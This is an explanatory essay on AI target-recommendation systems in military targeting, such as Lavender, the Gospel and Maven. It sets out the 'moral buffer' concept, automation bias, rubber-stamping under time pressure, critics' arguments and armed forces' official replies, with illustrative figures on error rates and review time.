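# Fast target approval in AI targeting tools and the moral buffer

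## How targets are approved, and what a moral buffer is

A target-recommendation system is software that suggests people, buildings or objects to attack and leaves the approval to a person. Several armed forces now use such systems, and people disagree about how meaningful that approval is when suggestions arrive quickly. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the linked news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call how they worked through lists of suspects that a program had marked. One of them spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, according to *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026). The Israeli army disputed this account of its reviews. Critics say that approval at this pace is a formality and makes killing psychologically easier. Armed forces answer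 that people still decide and that the software gives them more time to judge. A third group blames orders and casualty rules more than any program.

### From information to a strike

In target approval, an authorised person accepts a suggested target for attack. This comes late in a long procedure, which the United States describes in its public manual of joint targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Other countries divide the work differently, and even allies disagree on terms. The United States entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine because the alliance defines a "target" more broadly than American officers do. Still, any force that bombs from a list needs to do most of the following jobs, though it may skip some.

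The work begins with target development, in which analysts and targeting officers break down part of the enemy's forces, such as its air defences, into components, then single targets, then the parts of a target that matter, such as an airfield's runway. They assess how much the enemy would miss each one, how soon the enemy could replace it and how hard it would be to damage, and record the answers in an electronic folder. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), this is mainly the job of the command that runs the campaign, with help from national intelligence agencies. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) highlighted the standards' warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do the United States strategic harm.

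Vetting is a check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. In American doctrine it is optional. The commander asks for it when there is a high risk that analysts have misidentified a target, or when civilians may also use the target. Intelligence agencies then give an opinion, which does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies and draw attention away from the riskiest ones. So expert attention was scarce, and officially rationed, even when people produced targets by hand. If software multiplies the suggestions and the number of experts stays the same, each suggestion gets less expert attention.

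Legal review happens mostly at a step called validation. A board checks each proposed target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises but does not decide, and the commander is responsible for validating targets. Hospitals, schools and the embassies of neutral countries go on a separate no-strike list. The law also requires an attacker to verify that a target is military, regardless of what any list contains.

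Trained staff then estimate the harm to civilians from each weapon that might work. They already use computers for this, since the estimates draw on models of what a given munition does to a given structure. But the Joint Chiefs rule out authorising a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and where the concern about civilian harm exceeds the limits set for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Casualty rules also apply at this stage. These are orders that set how many expected civilian deaths an officer may accept for a type of target, and which officers may accept them.

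Subordinate commanders nominate validated targets, staff merge the nominations into one ranked list, and the overall commander approves, rejects or changes the list. Units then receive their orders, plan their missions, locate the target, confirm its identity and attack. Afterwards, analysts estimate the damage and recommend a second attack if the first fell short. They mainly assess whether the weapon had its effect, so they may not discover that the target was the wrong man. A false positive (a person or object wrongly marked as a lawful target) can therefore go unnoticed throughout the procedure.

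Target-recommendation systems now do the first step in this sequence, drawing up candidates, which people used to do. Alongside them, image-recognition programs sort the footage from which analysts build their folders. Vetting, legal review and the estimate of civilian harm formally stay the same, but the people who do this work have more to get through. Amoroso and colleagues describe the result in Gaza as a bottleneck at the point of human decision. A figure for throughput, the number of targets that pass a given stage in a given time, therefore means little unless one knows whether it counts targets suggested, approved or struck.

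### A place on a list and an order to strike

Officers use "approval" for two acts. A commander who approves a target list accepts that the force may attack the targets on it in a certain order of priority. An officer who authorises a strike releases a particular weapon at a particular place and moment, which can be long after the list was approved. The list may also hold more targets than the force can attack in the period, so staff draw a line across it where they expect resources to run out. The force may still leave targets above the line untouched or attack some below it. Before an attack, planners must check again whether the target still matters and whether they have its location right.

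For some targets there is no time for such an interval. American doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which deals with planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with unplanned targets that turn up, usually within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in both but concede that officers may know less about a fleeting target. When one aircraft carries both the camera and the bomb, its crew may find, identify and attack a target with a much shorter approval process.

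Quick approval therefore predates AI, but target-recommendation systems may lead people to approve other targets as quickly as fleeting ones. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity of time from induced scarcity. Officers who watch for nuclear attack face inherent scarcity, since a missile typically lands within 30 minutes of launch. Scarcity is induced when superiors press reviewers to keep pace with a machine, even though many of the suspects on the list would still be there the next day.

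### Sixty strikes in ten months

Hans Vreeland was the targeting officer of a small US Marine task force at Al Asad Airbase in Iraq in 2016, during the campaign against the Islamic State. Vreeland (2019), in *Targeting the Islamic State*, counted 60 deliberate strikes in a ten-month deployment, or about one every five days. He and his colleagues developed perhaps as many other targets that were never struck.

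One of the 60 took several months. The Islamic State was using a former Iraqi army depot to make and store weapons. The site covered more than 45 square kilometres and had over a hundred large bunkers, and Vreeland had to work out which of them were in use. Most of the work was watching video. A pilot flew a drone in circles over a tiny part of the site while an analyst in the next seat noted any activity. Vreeland then went through the same footage, which at least two people had already watched, and pasted stills into PowerPoint. Aircraft from seven countries attacked the depot on 31 October 2016. He was confident that AI would have cut the months to weeks. By the time he wrote this he worked for Anduril, which sells autonomous drones and military software, so he had an interest in making that claim, but his account of how tedious the work was is easy to believe.

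Another of Vreeland's targets shows that a listed target can still need a judgment before it is struck. Reports indicated that the Islamic State kept weapons in an adobe house by the Euphrates before ferrying them across the river. Higher headquarters approved the house as a target on condition that someone watch it before the attack, because civilians used the road in front. On the day, two aircraft were about to begin their final approach when four men walked into view and went inside. The officer relaying instructions to the pilots telephoned to ask whether the men were armed and whether the target was still valid. The men had been visible for a few seconds on a poor picture, and Vreeland could not tell whether they carried weapons. He judged from everything the task force had seen there before that they belonged to the Islamic State, though he does not claim to be sure that they were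 fighters. The strike went ahead a few minutes later.

This last check took barely longer than the one in the Gaza testimony, but it would be odd to call it a formality, because Vreeland had built the file himself and knew what an ordinary day at the house looked like. He may still have been wrong. Review time, the time a person spends examining one suggested target before accepting or rejecting it, is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In twenty seconds, someone who has followed a target for weeks can scrutinize it much more thoroughly than someone seeing the name for the first time on a screen.

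### Recommendations, scores and thresholds

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A target-recommendation system only gives advice, which its user can accept, revise or reject. Some weapons fall in between. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2006) recounts that crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution in the Iraq war. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Under a veto arrangement, the attack proceeds if the crew does nothing, whereas a recommended target is left alone unless the reviewer acts. Critics of fast approval think that enough pressure from superiors can make this difference very small.

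Three systems come up most often in the dispute. Lavender, an Israeli system, marks individual people as suspected members of armed groups. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), also Israeli, suggests buildings and other structures as targets. The Maven Smart System is American software that combines data from many sources on one display and helps officers find and nominate targets. It is related to an earlier program, Project Maven, which analysed drone footage and which Vreeland wished he had had.

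To decide who or what goes on a target list, a system can use a confidence score, which ranks how strongly the data about a person or object fit the target category. Those scoring above a set threshold go on the list. The name "confidence" is misleading because a score of 90 out of 100 may mean only that a person's data resemble those of known fighters more closely than most people's do, not that 90 of every 100 people with that score are fighters. To find out how often the system is right at a given score, someone has to check a sample of cases against independent evidence.

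Fighters are usually a small minority of the people a system scores, so even a threshold that wrongly marks a small percentage of civilians can produce a list with many errors. Imagine a city of 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters. If the system catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of everybody else, the list holds 1,800 fighters and 980 other people. About 35 per cent of the names are then false positives, although the system was right about 99 per cent of civilians. If a higher threshold catches 60 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 0.2 per cent of everybody else, the list shrinks to 1,396 names, of which 196, or 14 per cent, are wrong. Whoever sets the threshold therefore determines, before review begins, both how many names reviewers receive and what share of them are wrong.

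Amoroso and colleagues point out that nobody can predict from a system's accuracy statistics how it will behave in a single case. Even with a well-tested error rate, the reviewer knows at best that some proportion of the list is wrong, and still has to find out whether a particular name is one of the errors.

### The moral buffer

Cummings used the term in the title of *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), a paper on the controls of weapons that need little human supervision. In 2006 she described a moral buffer as a form of distancing and compartmentalisation, created by an object or process such as a computer interface or an automated recommendation, that allows people to detach themselves morally from their actions. The buffer lets users feel less responsible for harm they help to cause, though a court may still hold them fully responsible. Cummings relates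 it to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the way people suspend self-censure in order to behave badly. A moral buffer is something outside the person that makes this disengagement easier. She thought that even the cheerful cartoon dog used as the help feature in a military planning tool might contribute to a moral buffer. She presented these buffers as a danger for designers to consider, and her 2006 paper reports no experiment of her own on weapons crews.

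Physical distance can help create a moral buffer, and Cummings discusses missiles fired from over 1,000 miles away. But a buffer can also exist when the person affected is close by. Her example is APACHE, a scoring system hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. A doctor at the bedside could come to feel that the computer, rather than anyone in the room, had decided to turn off life support.

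Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. This failure of checking can occur even when there is no guilt to soften. In a laboratory task that Cummings cites, where no one's life was at stake, participants had to watch a set of gauges while doing a tracking exercise. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed wrong prompts from a computer although they had contrary evidence and could have verified it. Conversely, an officer could, at least in principle, check a recommendation carefully, find it sound, and still take comfort in the thought that the machine chose the man.

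Rubber-stamping is approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the facts of the case. For example, an officer who has to clear 200 names by evening might sign each one without opening the folder. He may do this even if he does not trust the software, because he expects blame for a rejection that turns out badly but none for an approval, an incentive that Amoroso and colleagues also describe. He may also be troubled by it afterwards, in which case no moral buffer has protected him. A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer with a good list will also approve nearly every name. Telling the two apart would require adding some names that should be rejected and checking whether the reviewer rejects them.

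## The critics' argument: fast approval makes killing easier

Critics of fast approval rarely set out their case step by step, and most of them defend only part of it. Put together, it has five premises:

1. The list of suggested targets outgrows the time people have to study each entry.
2. Reviewers then check the machine's output instead of judging the target.
3. A score from an impersonal source lets them treat the judgment as already made.
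4. They therefore feel less responsible for the deaths that follow.
5. As a result, armed forces kill more people, or kill with less care, than they otherwise would.

Some critics add that killing people this way is wrong even when everyone on the list is a lawful target.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what reviewers find out, while 3 and 4 are about how they see their own role. Either pair could lead to premise 5 without the other. If reviewers miss errors because they have no time, the wrong people die regardless of how the reviewers feel. Even with plenty of time, reviewers may approve people they would otherwise have spared if they feel that the decision was never theirs. Only this second route involves a moral buffer, so a critic who shows that hurried reviewers miss errors has not yet shown that they feel less responsible.

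### The queue

How long a reviewer can spend on each target depends on how many people share the work, how long they work and how many targets they have to get through:

average review time = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ targets

In 2024 +972 Magazine reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Reviewing each of them once would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per person, or 37,000 hours at one hour per person. Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day would finish in just over a day at the faster pace and in about six months at the slower one. The 37,000 figure counts people the program marked, not approved strikes, and the number that reached a reviewer may have been much smaller.

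The formula also shows that a long list does not force anyone to decide in 20 seconds, because people choose the deadline, the number of reviewers and the threshold. Given a month, the same twenty reviewers would have nearly ten minutes per name. In the imaginary city with 2,000 fighters, the higher threshold roughly halved the list, which would double the time for each name, but it also missed 600 more fighters. The formula gives only an average, so a team that could tell the easy cases from the hard ones could decide the easy ones in seconds and spend a day on each hard one.

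Critics think reviewers hurry, even when they could take longer, partly because they are under pressure to produce targets. An Israeli source whom Amoroso and colleagues cite compared the work to a factory and said that the team felt judged by how many targets it produced. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also links the loss of deliberation to measuring success by the speed and scale of targeting. This explanation makes premise 1 more believable, but it also partly blames superiors, which brings the critics close to people who think that orders matter more than software.

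A queue of targets can affect reviewers even when nobody is hurrying them. Another Israeli officer said that if an attack was called off, you did not care and moved straight on to the next target, because with the system "the targets never end". A reviewer may feel that rejecting a name changes nothing, since another will take its place, even though the rejection could save that man's life.

The queue also limits what reviewers see. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this the triage trap. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the commander can still see the other plausible targets. In the triage trap, the program has already filtered out the alternatives, including the option of not striking, and the commander can only approve or reject what is left. More time per entry would not help with this, because the missing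 options are not in the queue.

### The short review

In 20 seconds a reviewer can hardly find out whether a man is a fighter or who lives with him, but can answer easier questions, such as whether the entry is complete and the person is male. According to premise 2, reviewers answer the easier question instead of the harder one. Amoroso and colleagues explain this switch with a habit of mind that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". People build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as though it did not exist. The fact that would clear the man, perhaps that his cousin now uses his phone, is not on the reviewer's screen, and someone would have to look for it. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that automation bias can turn the human user into a "passive approver" of what the system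 recommends.

Still, a crude check can remove some errors. Suppose that all the fighters in the imaginary city are men and that half of the 980 wrongly marked people are women. Checking each person's sex then removes 490 wrong names and lowers the share of false positives from 35 per cent to 21. But the check does not protect civilian men, and the real gain would probably be smaller, because a program that looks for people who resemble fighters is likely to mark far more men than women by mistake.

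A commentary in the American online magazine Responsible Statecraft takes premise 2 much further. It claims that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing, because he cannot inspect the reasoning behind the recommendation. This seems too strong, because a reviewer who doesn't know how the program chose a man can still use other evidence to find out whether the man is a fighter, as Vreeland did when he watched the drone footage himself. But checking other evidence takes far longer than 20 seconds, so an opaque program does the most damage when the reviewer has no time to do it.

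Premise 2 depends on whether people miss a machine's errors when they have little time to look, which has to be tested by experiment. Without experimental evidence, the argument is plausible but incomplete, because a reviewer who has learned where a system tends to go wrong could know what to look for.

### The score and its impersonal source

A confidence score can influence even a reviewer with unlimited time. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. Talbert thinks confidence scores have this effect and proposes hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded his own judgment.

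Another reason is that a numerical score looks like a settled judgement. *Military AI and the Illusion of Authority* (Weirich, 2024) applies the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that a clear, neatly quantified message can lull people into accepting it without further inquiry. A reviewer reading a folder of ambiguous reports is prompted to form his own view, but if he sees "90 out of 100" he may assume that someone has already made the judgement. He may then think his job is only to confirm that the process was followed. Talbert counts "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

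The impersonal source adds to this. When a human analyst proposes a name, the reviewer can ask her what she saw and how sure she is, and can hear if she hesitates. He cannot question a score in that way. The score also seems to come from nobody, although people chose the data and set the threshold. Weirich stresses that this impression is false, since people gave the program its parameters and people choose to act on its list. Premise 3 requires only that the reviewer have the impression, since it concerns his state of mind.

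### Feeling less responsible

The fullest account of how this state of mind might come about is from the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary people come to take part in mass violence. He named three processes that weaken moral restraint: authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation. Renic and Schwarz (2023) apply them to autonomous weapons in *Crimes of Dispassion*.

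Kelman uses "authorisation" to mean that a legitimate authority orders or condones the violence, so people stop applying their own standards. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can gain similar authority without giving orders, because it seems neutral and cleverer than its users. A commander may defer to the machine as readily as an operator does.

Speed matters most in routinisation, where an organisation breaks killing into small repeated tasks. People then have fewer decisions to make and concentrate on doing their own task correctly. For example, a reviewer on his hundredth name of the day may be thinking about whether he filled in the form properly.

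Dehumanisation reduces the person on the list to an entry. Renic and Schwarz quote an American intelligence source on the US drone programme, who said that analysts ended up calling the people they followed "selectors" instead of using their names. He said this happened before anyone had considered whether the killing was legitimate. Kelman believed that dehumanisation also diminishes those who do the killing, because they stop acting on their own values.

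Cummings suggested a simpler mechanism. People who work in a group tend to feel less responsible for the task than people who work alone, which psychologists call social loafing. She thought that users might come to see a computer as another member of the group and hand part of the responsibility to it. She offered this as a hypothesis and asked for more research.

The best-known testimony for premise 4 comes from an Israeli officer whom Weirich quotes: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is one person's remark, and by "easier" he might have meant that he felt less guilt or only that the work was less upsetting. He had just said that he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Weirich takes the passage as a sign of a dulled conscience, but a defender of the software could quote it too, because a grieving soldier,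 unlike a program, may kill out of revenge.

### More killing, or less careful killing

Premise 5 makes a comparison, but critics often don't say what they are comparing against. In one version, the claim is that more people die. That follows only if approval was limiting the number of strikes. Suppose an air force can strike 50 targets a day and its commanders already approve 80. More suggestions will then change which targets it hits, but not how many. If aircraft are idle because there are too few approved targets, every extra approval may add a strike. Amoroso and colleagues think that human decision was the limiting step in Gaza, in which case faster approval would matter a great deal, but their evidence is the testimony of people who worked on the lists.

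In the other version of the argument, killing becomes less careful, even if there is no more of it. Amoroso and colleagues argue this on legal grounds, citing press reports that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten. They argue that a force that knows this and hardly checks the list accepts as a virtual certainty that it will attack people it has no right to attack. The argument is sound if the reports are right, and it does not depend on what anyone feels.

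To show that a target-recommendation system makes killing less careful, a critic would need to compare it with what the same force would have done without it, and no such comparison appears in these works. The comparison matters because people also make terrible mistakes without software. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite a finding that human misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan.

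Renic and Schwarz draw on history instead. In Vietnam, the Defense Department under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead, and American soldiers came to treat almost anyone in ordinary rural clothing as a possible enemy. In the drone programme, officials first promised to strike only confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but standards slipped as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. These cases show that systematic killing can weaken restraint even in an army whose rules require it. They are weaker evidence about software, because in Vietnam the pressure came from a measure of success that officials had chosen. Renic and Schwarz accept that the problem is not specific to any one technology, but argue that autonomous weapons make it worse.

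Schwarz makes the blunter claim, in Tank's interview *Elke Schwarz*, that AI-enabled weapons have brought greater tolerance for violence rather than less violence. That may be true, but tolerance is hard to measure, and a war's violence has many other causes.

### Wrong even when the list is accurate

Renic and Schwarz would object even to a program that made no mistakes. They argue that an autonomous weapon is morally worse than a remotely piloted drone that carries the same missile and does the same harm, because of how the target was chosen. In their view, people deserve not to be hunted by systems that cannot weigh their moral worth. The late human rights lawyer Christof Heyns made a related point about the victim, who cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity because there is only a machine on the other side.

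The dignity objection applies to target-recommendation systems, which leave the approval to a person, only to the extent that this person approves targets without really considering them. If a reviewer has really considered the man's case, a being capable of weighing his worth has done so, whatever drew the reviewer's attention to him. If the reviewer only glanced at the entry, the man is in much the same position as the victim of an autonomous weapon. So the objection depends on premise 2 but not on premise 5.

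The dignity argument also has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose analysts working by hand produce a list of 1,000 people that includes 300 civilians, and a program produces a list of 1,000 that includes 200. Someone who puts dignity first may have to prefer the analysts' list, even though using it would kill 100 more civilians, or else admit that accuracy can outweigh dignity. Renic and Schwarz mostly avoid this choice by doubting that such systems would be as accurate in a real war as their defenders suppose. Their doubt is reasonable, but it brings the dispute back to error rates.

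### Who speaks of a moral buffer

Of these writers, only Cummings uses the term "moral buffer". The others make related claims in their own words. The differences matter because evidence against one claim may not weaken another.

Weirich comes closest to making this argument. She writes about Lavender itself, and says that alienation from the causes and consequences of our actions "dulls the conscience", which is nearly the same claim as premise 4. She bases it on the speed of the work and the authority of the number, much as the argument does in premises 1 and 3. She wrote within days of the first report on Lavender and takes its account as given.

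Renic and Schwarz speak of an erosion of moral agency, which is broader than a loss of felt responsibility. A person could feel fully responsible and still have lost the ability to understand or stop what he was taking part in. They write about autonomous weapons but extend their conclusion to "AI-infused killing more broadly", and their remarks about operators who must act on incoming information within seconds apply well enough to a hurried reviewer. Their claims about weapons with no human in the process carry over less easily. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that even autonomous weapons make no decisions and only carry out targeting rules that humans programmed. Renic and Schwarz call such observations true but incomplete, partly because developers have to train these systems and cannot simply program them. Schwarz and Renic returned to the dispute in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic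 Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's article.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo reject the common assumption that such tools are harmless because they only support a human decision. They read the reports from Gaza as showing that these tools now help to identify, select and nominate targets, and may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that carry legal weight. They name cognitive bias, system error and speed as the causes. Their argument is a version of premises 1 and 2.

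Amoroso and colleagues also focus on the failure of human review. They think one of the reviewer's main functions is to catch the machine's mistakes, and that a reviewer without the time or freedom to do so provides only a façade of control. They discuss responsibility mainly as the reviewer's fear of blame for overruling the program, but a reviewer who fears blame may still feel responsible. Their argument would apply equally to a reviewer who felt very guilty about the killing.

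### Three invented reviewers

The five premises describe a typical case in which the queue is long, the review is short, the machine supplies a score and the reviewer feels little. Imagining reviewers for whom only some of these conditions hold shows how much each premise contributes to the argument.

An officer might approve 200 names in an evening, at 20 seconds each, and then lie awake, sure that some of them were innocent and that he is responsible for their deaths. Premises 1 and 2 are true of him, but premise 4 is false. Some people do react this way. Renic and Schwarz open their article with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt immense guilt over his relatively minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima, and they acknowledge the many accounts of psychological strain in drone warfare. They see the drone programme's dehumanising effect mainly among policymakers, and less among those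 who carried out the strikes.

A critic can reply that the reviewer's anguish did nothing for the people on the list, who still got 20 seconds each. That is correct, and it preserves premise 5 through premises 1 and 2, but it leaves the moral buffer out of the explanation. The critic could also say that the buffer worked while the reviewer was approving names and failed at night. This is possible too, but the critic should then specify in advance when the buffer is supposed to bring relief. Otherwise, a calm reviewer and a tormented one would both count as evidence for the same theory.

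**Slow but indifferent.** Another officer spends an hour on every name. She opens the folder, calls the analysts, rejects one name in four, and goes home untroubled. Neither premise 1 nor premise 2 is true of her, so if she has a moral buffer, speed did not create it. Her indifference alone doesn't show that she has one. She may believe that the program made the decision, which would be a buffer, or she may know that the decision was hers and not mind.

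Either way, she is a problem for the step from premise 4 to premise 5, because she feels little yet is very careful. The most promising reply comes from Renic and Schwarz, who point out that rules and systems sometimes cover too many people, and that someone then has to notice and hold back. If her orders count every local policeman as a fighter, she will make certain that a man is a policeman and then approve him as a target. A colleague who felt the seriousness of the decision might have refused. The reply works only if people who feel more responsible refuse more often, which sounds right but needs evidence. Anyone who makes it must also give up the claim that longer reviews would solve the problem.

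**Approving a list that people made.** A third officer gets 200 names that analysts compiled by hand, without a program or scores. He trusts his colleagues, signs every page without opening a file, and sleeps well. He is rubber-stamping, and he may well feel that the analysts made the decision, so most of the argument applies to him too. This is a problem for premise 3, at least if that premise is supposed to explain what is special about software.

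Cummings's definition covers processes, so it already includes an officer who approves targets by office routine. Kelman was also writing about people who killed without any such software. A critic who accepts this has to explain what the software adds, and one answer is volume. Analysts can write only so many folders in a month, which used to limit how many names an officer could approve with little scrutiny. This answer seems strong because it requires no assumption about how people feel towards machines.

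A critic could also claim that people defer to a program more than to colleagues, or find it easier to shift the decision onto one. Neither is obvious, since an officer may trust an analyst he has known for years far more than new software, and he can tell himself that she will answer for her mistakes. But Weirich has identified a real difference in who can take responsibility. The analyst can in fact answer for her mistakes, because a superior or a court can ask her why she put a man on the list, whereas a program cannot bear any responsibility the officer passes to it.

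## The militaries' reply: people decide, and speed leaves them more time to judge

Armed forces agree with Weirich that a program cannot take responsibility for a death. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes a Pentagon official who told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with its operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". But the armed forces are more hopeful than the critics. They argue that a person still makes every decision to kill, and makes it better now that software does the tedious work that used to come first.

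### The official statements

In April 2024 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, a reply to the British newspaper's questions about Lavender. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions. The army did not say how long this examination takes.

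The IDF gave a fuller account in June 2024 in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which it has since revised. According to the IDF (2024), an analyst identifies a target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other professionals and weighing the legal and humanitarian considerations. The Gospel suggests physical objects for the analyst to research, and the analyst must explore each suggestion thoroughly before calling it a target. The army says both tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error.

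By this description the Gospel is a target-recommendation system. Whether Lavender is one depends on how analysts use it, whatever the army calls it. It does that job if they work through its entries as candidates for attack, but not if they only look people up in it.

American officials have been briefer. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. In a video on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, he said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools do in seconds work that once took hours or days, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He repeated in April that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. President Trump told Time magazine the same month that he wouldn't allow AI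 to make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America (2026) reported.

At a Senate hearing on 30 April, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained that she had not yet heard Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rule out AI making final targeting decisions. Hegseth said, "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made," and rejected any suggestion that AI was running targeting (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Lyngaas also quotes him as telling the committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Later in the hearing, Hegseth said that his department put AI first in everything it did so that it could respond faster.

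Officials see no conflict between these aims. In a memo to his commanders, Cooper wrote that a force that fights with discipline and obeys the law is "more lethal, not less", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). In its strongest form, the official argument is roughly that an officer who has all the evidence on one screen will notice contradictions that an exhausted colleague with nine programs open would miss, and will have hours left to think about them. Under this argument, she can also say no if she is still unsure, because nothing happens without her approval.

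### A person can decide and still rubber-stamp

Most critics of target-recommendation systems accept that a person approves the target. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* compared the Israeli army's account with that of the unnamed intelligence officers and found that both had a human in the loop. So the official statements mainly address a charge about autonomous weapons, which most of these critics aren't making.

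"A human decides" can mean that the attack would not have happened without someone's assent. An officer who signs off on 200 names without opening a folder decides in this sense, because he could have refused. The phrase can also mean that the officer would have decided differently if the facts had been different, which rules out rubber-stamping. Cooper's and Hegseth's words, taken at face value, establish only the first claim, and critics doubt the second.

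To support the second claim, an army could publish how often reviewers reject suggestions and why, or the results of tests in which it planted false names on a list. None of these official statements includes such figures. The closest evidence comes from the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whose defence of the army Elliott discusses. Mimran says that lawyers and commanders at times reject a machine's proposed targets and send them back. If so, approval isn't automatic, but "at times" could mean one target in three or one in a thousand.

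The Israeli statements also mostly describe what directives require. An order to examine every target independently is better evidence of what analysts should have done in October 2023 than of what they did. Elliott suggests that both accounts may be honest, with the army describing the system's design and the officers describing its use under pressure. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. I would not read much into that, since armies keep such details secret and Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts.

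Defenders of the software therefore need to point to more than human approval. They can argue that approval is one check among many, that the software gives people more time to judge, that slow decisions also lead to deaths, and that a program feels no anger.

### One check among many

Many people help decide on a strike, so a short look at one stage may reveal little about how carefully the target was reviewed overall. In the United States, officers nominate a target, lawyers review it and a three-star commander usually approves it, a former senior defence official said in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Mimran and Dahan call the use of Lavender and the Gospel "a very preliminary" part of the Israeli process. They say more senior intelligence officers and legal advisers then study the recommendations in a "target room". If they are right, the 20 seconds may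 have been an early human look at the target, followed by slower ones.

This is a good argument if the checks are independent. In the imaginary city, the list has 1,800 fighters and 980 other people. Suppose three reviewers in turn each catch half of the remaining errors and never reject a fighter. About 122 wrong names remain, or 6 per cent of the reviewed list. But if all three read the same summary and overlook the same errors, 490 wrong names remain, or 21 per cent, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed.

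The Israeli case gives some reason to worry about this. A former senior military official said in an article carried by the NZ Herald that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from AI, which made it hard to evaluate. A commander who doesn't know which suggestions came from AI can't be more careful with them. According to the same article, an internal audit found that some of the army's Arabic-language systems misunderstood slang. The article also reports that the army used data-mining software to estimate civilian harm, so some later checks relied on software too.

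Later reviewers also need time. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in roughly the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were available for targeting at any moment and doubts that they could have reviewed targets diligently at that pace. His figures support the army's case more than he acknowledges, because ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each, 50 times the 20 seconds in the testimony. However, the number of lawyers is a guess, and the hourly figure excludes any targets they reviewed and rejected.

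A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments below Elliott's article that not every file needs a lawyer. He had reviewed thousands of them and thought it best for a lawyer to read each one where possible, but he didn't think an army's failure to manage this in a large war was a sign of a permissive culture. He also recalled several times when his concerns stopped a strike that would have killed civilians. His account is good testimony that later checks can work, which is also a reason to worry when there is no time for them.

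An error can also pass through the whole American chain. A US strike in February 2026 apparently hit an Iranian school that was on a target list. Three people familiar with American vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated checks, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Nobody has shown that AI caused the mistake. In the Senate, Gillibrand asked Hegseth why he had made a 90 per cent cut to the division meant to help prevent civilian harm. He did not address the figure, but said every necessary resource was available at every level.

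Published evidence shows that the chain of checks exists, but so far no published evidence supports the claim that it keeps working when the number of suggested targets multiplies.

### The 97 per cent

The claim that speed leaves more time for judgment responds to a real problem. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that analysts used to consult several disconnected systems and even collect printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent "like 3 percent" of their time on analysis and the rest getting the data together.

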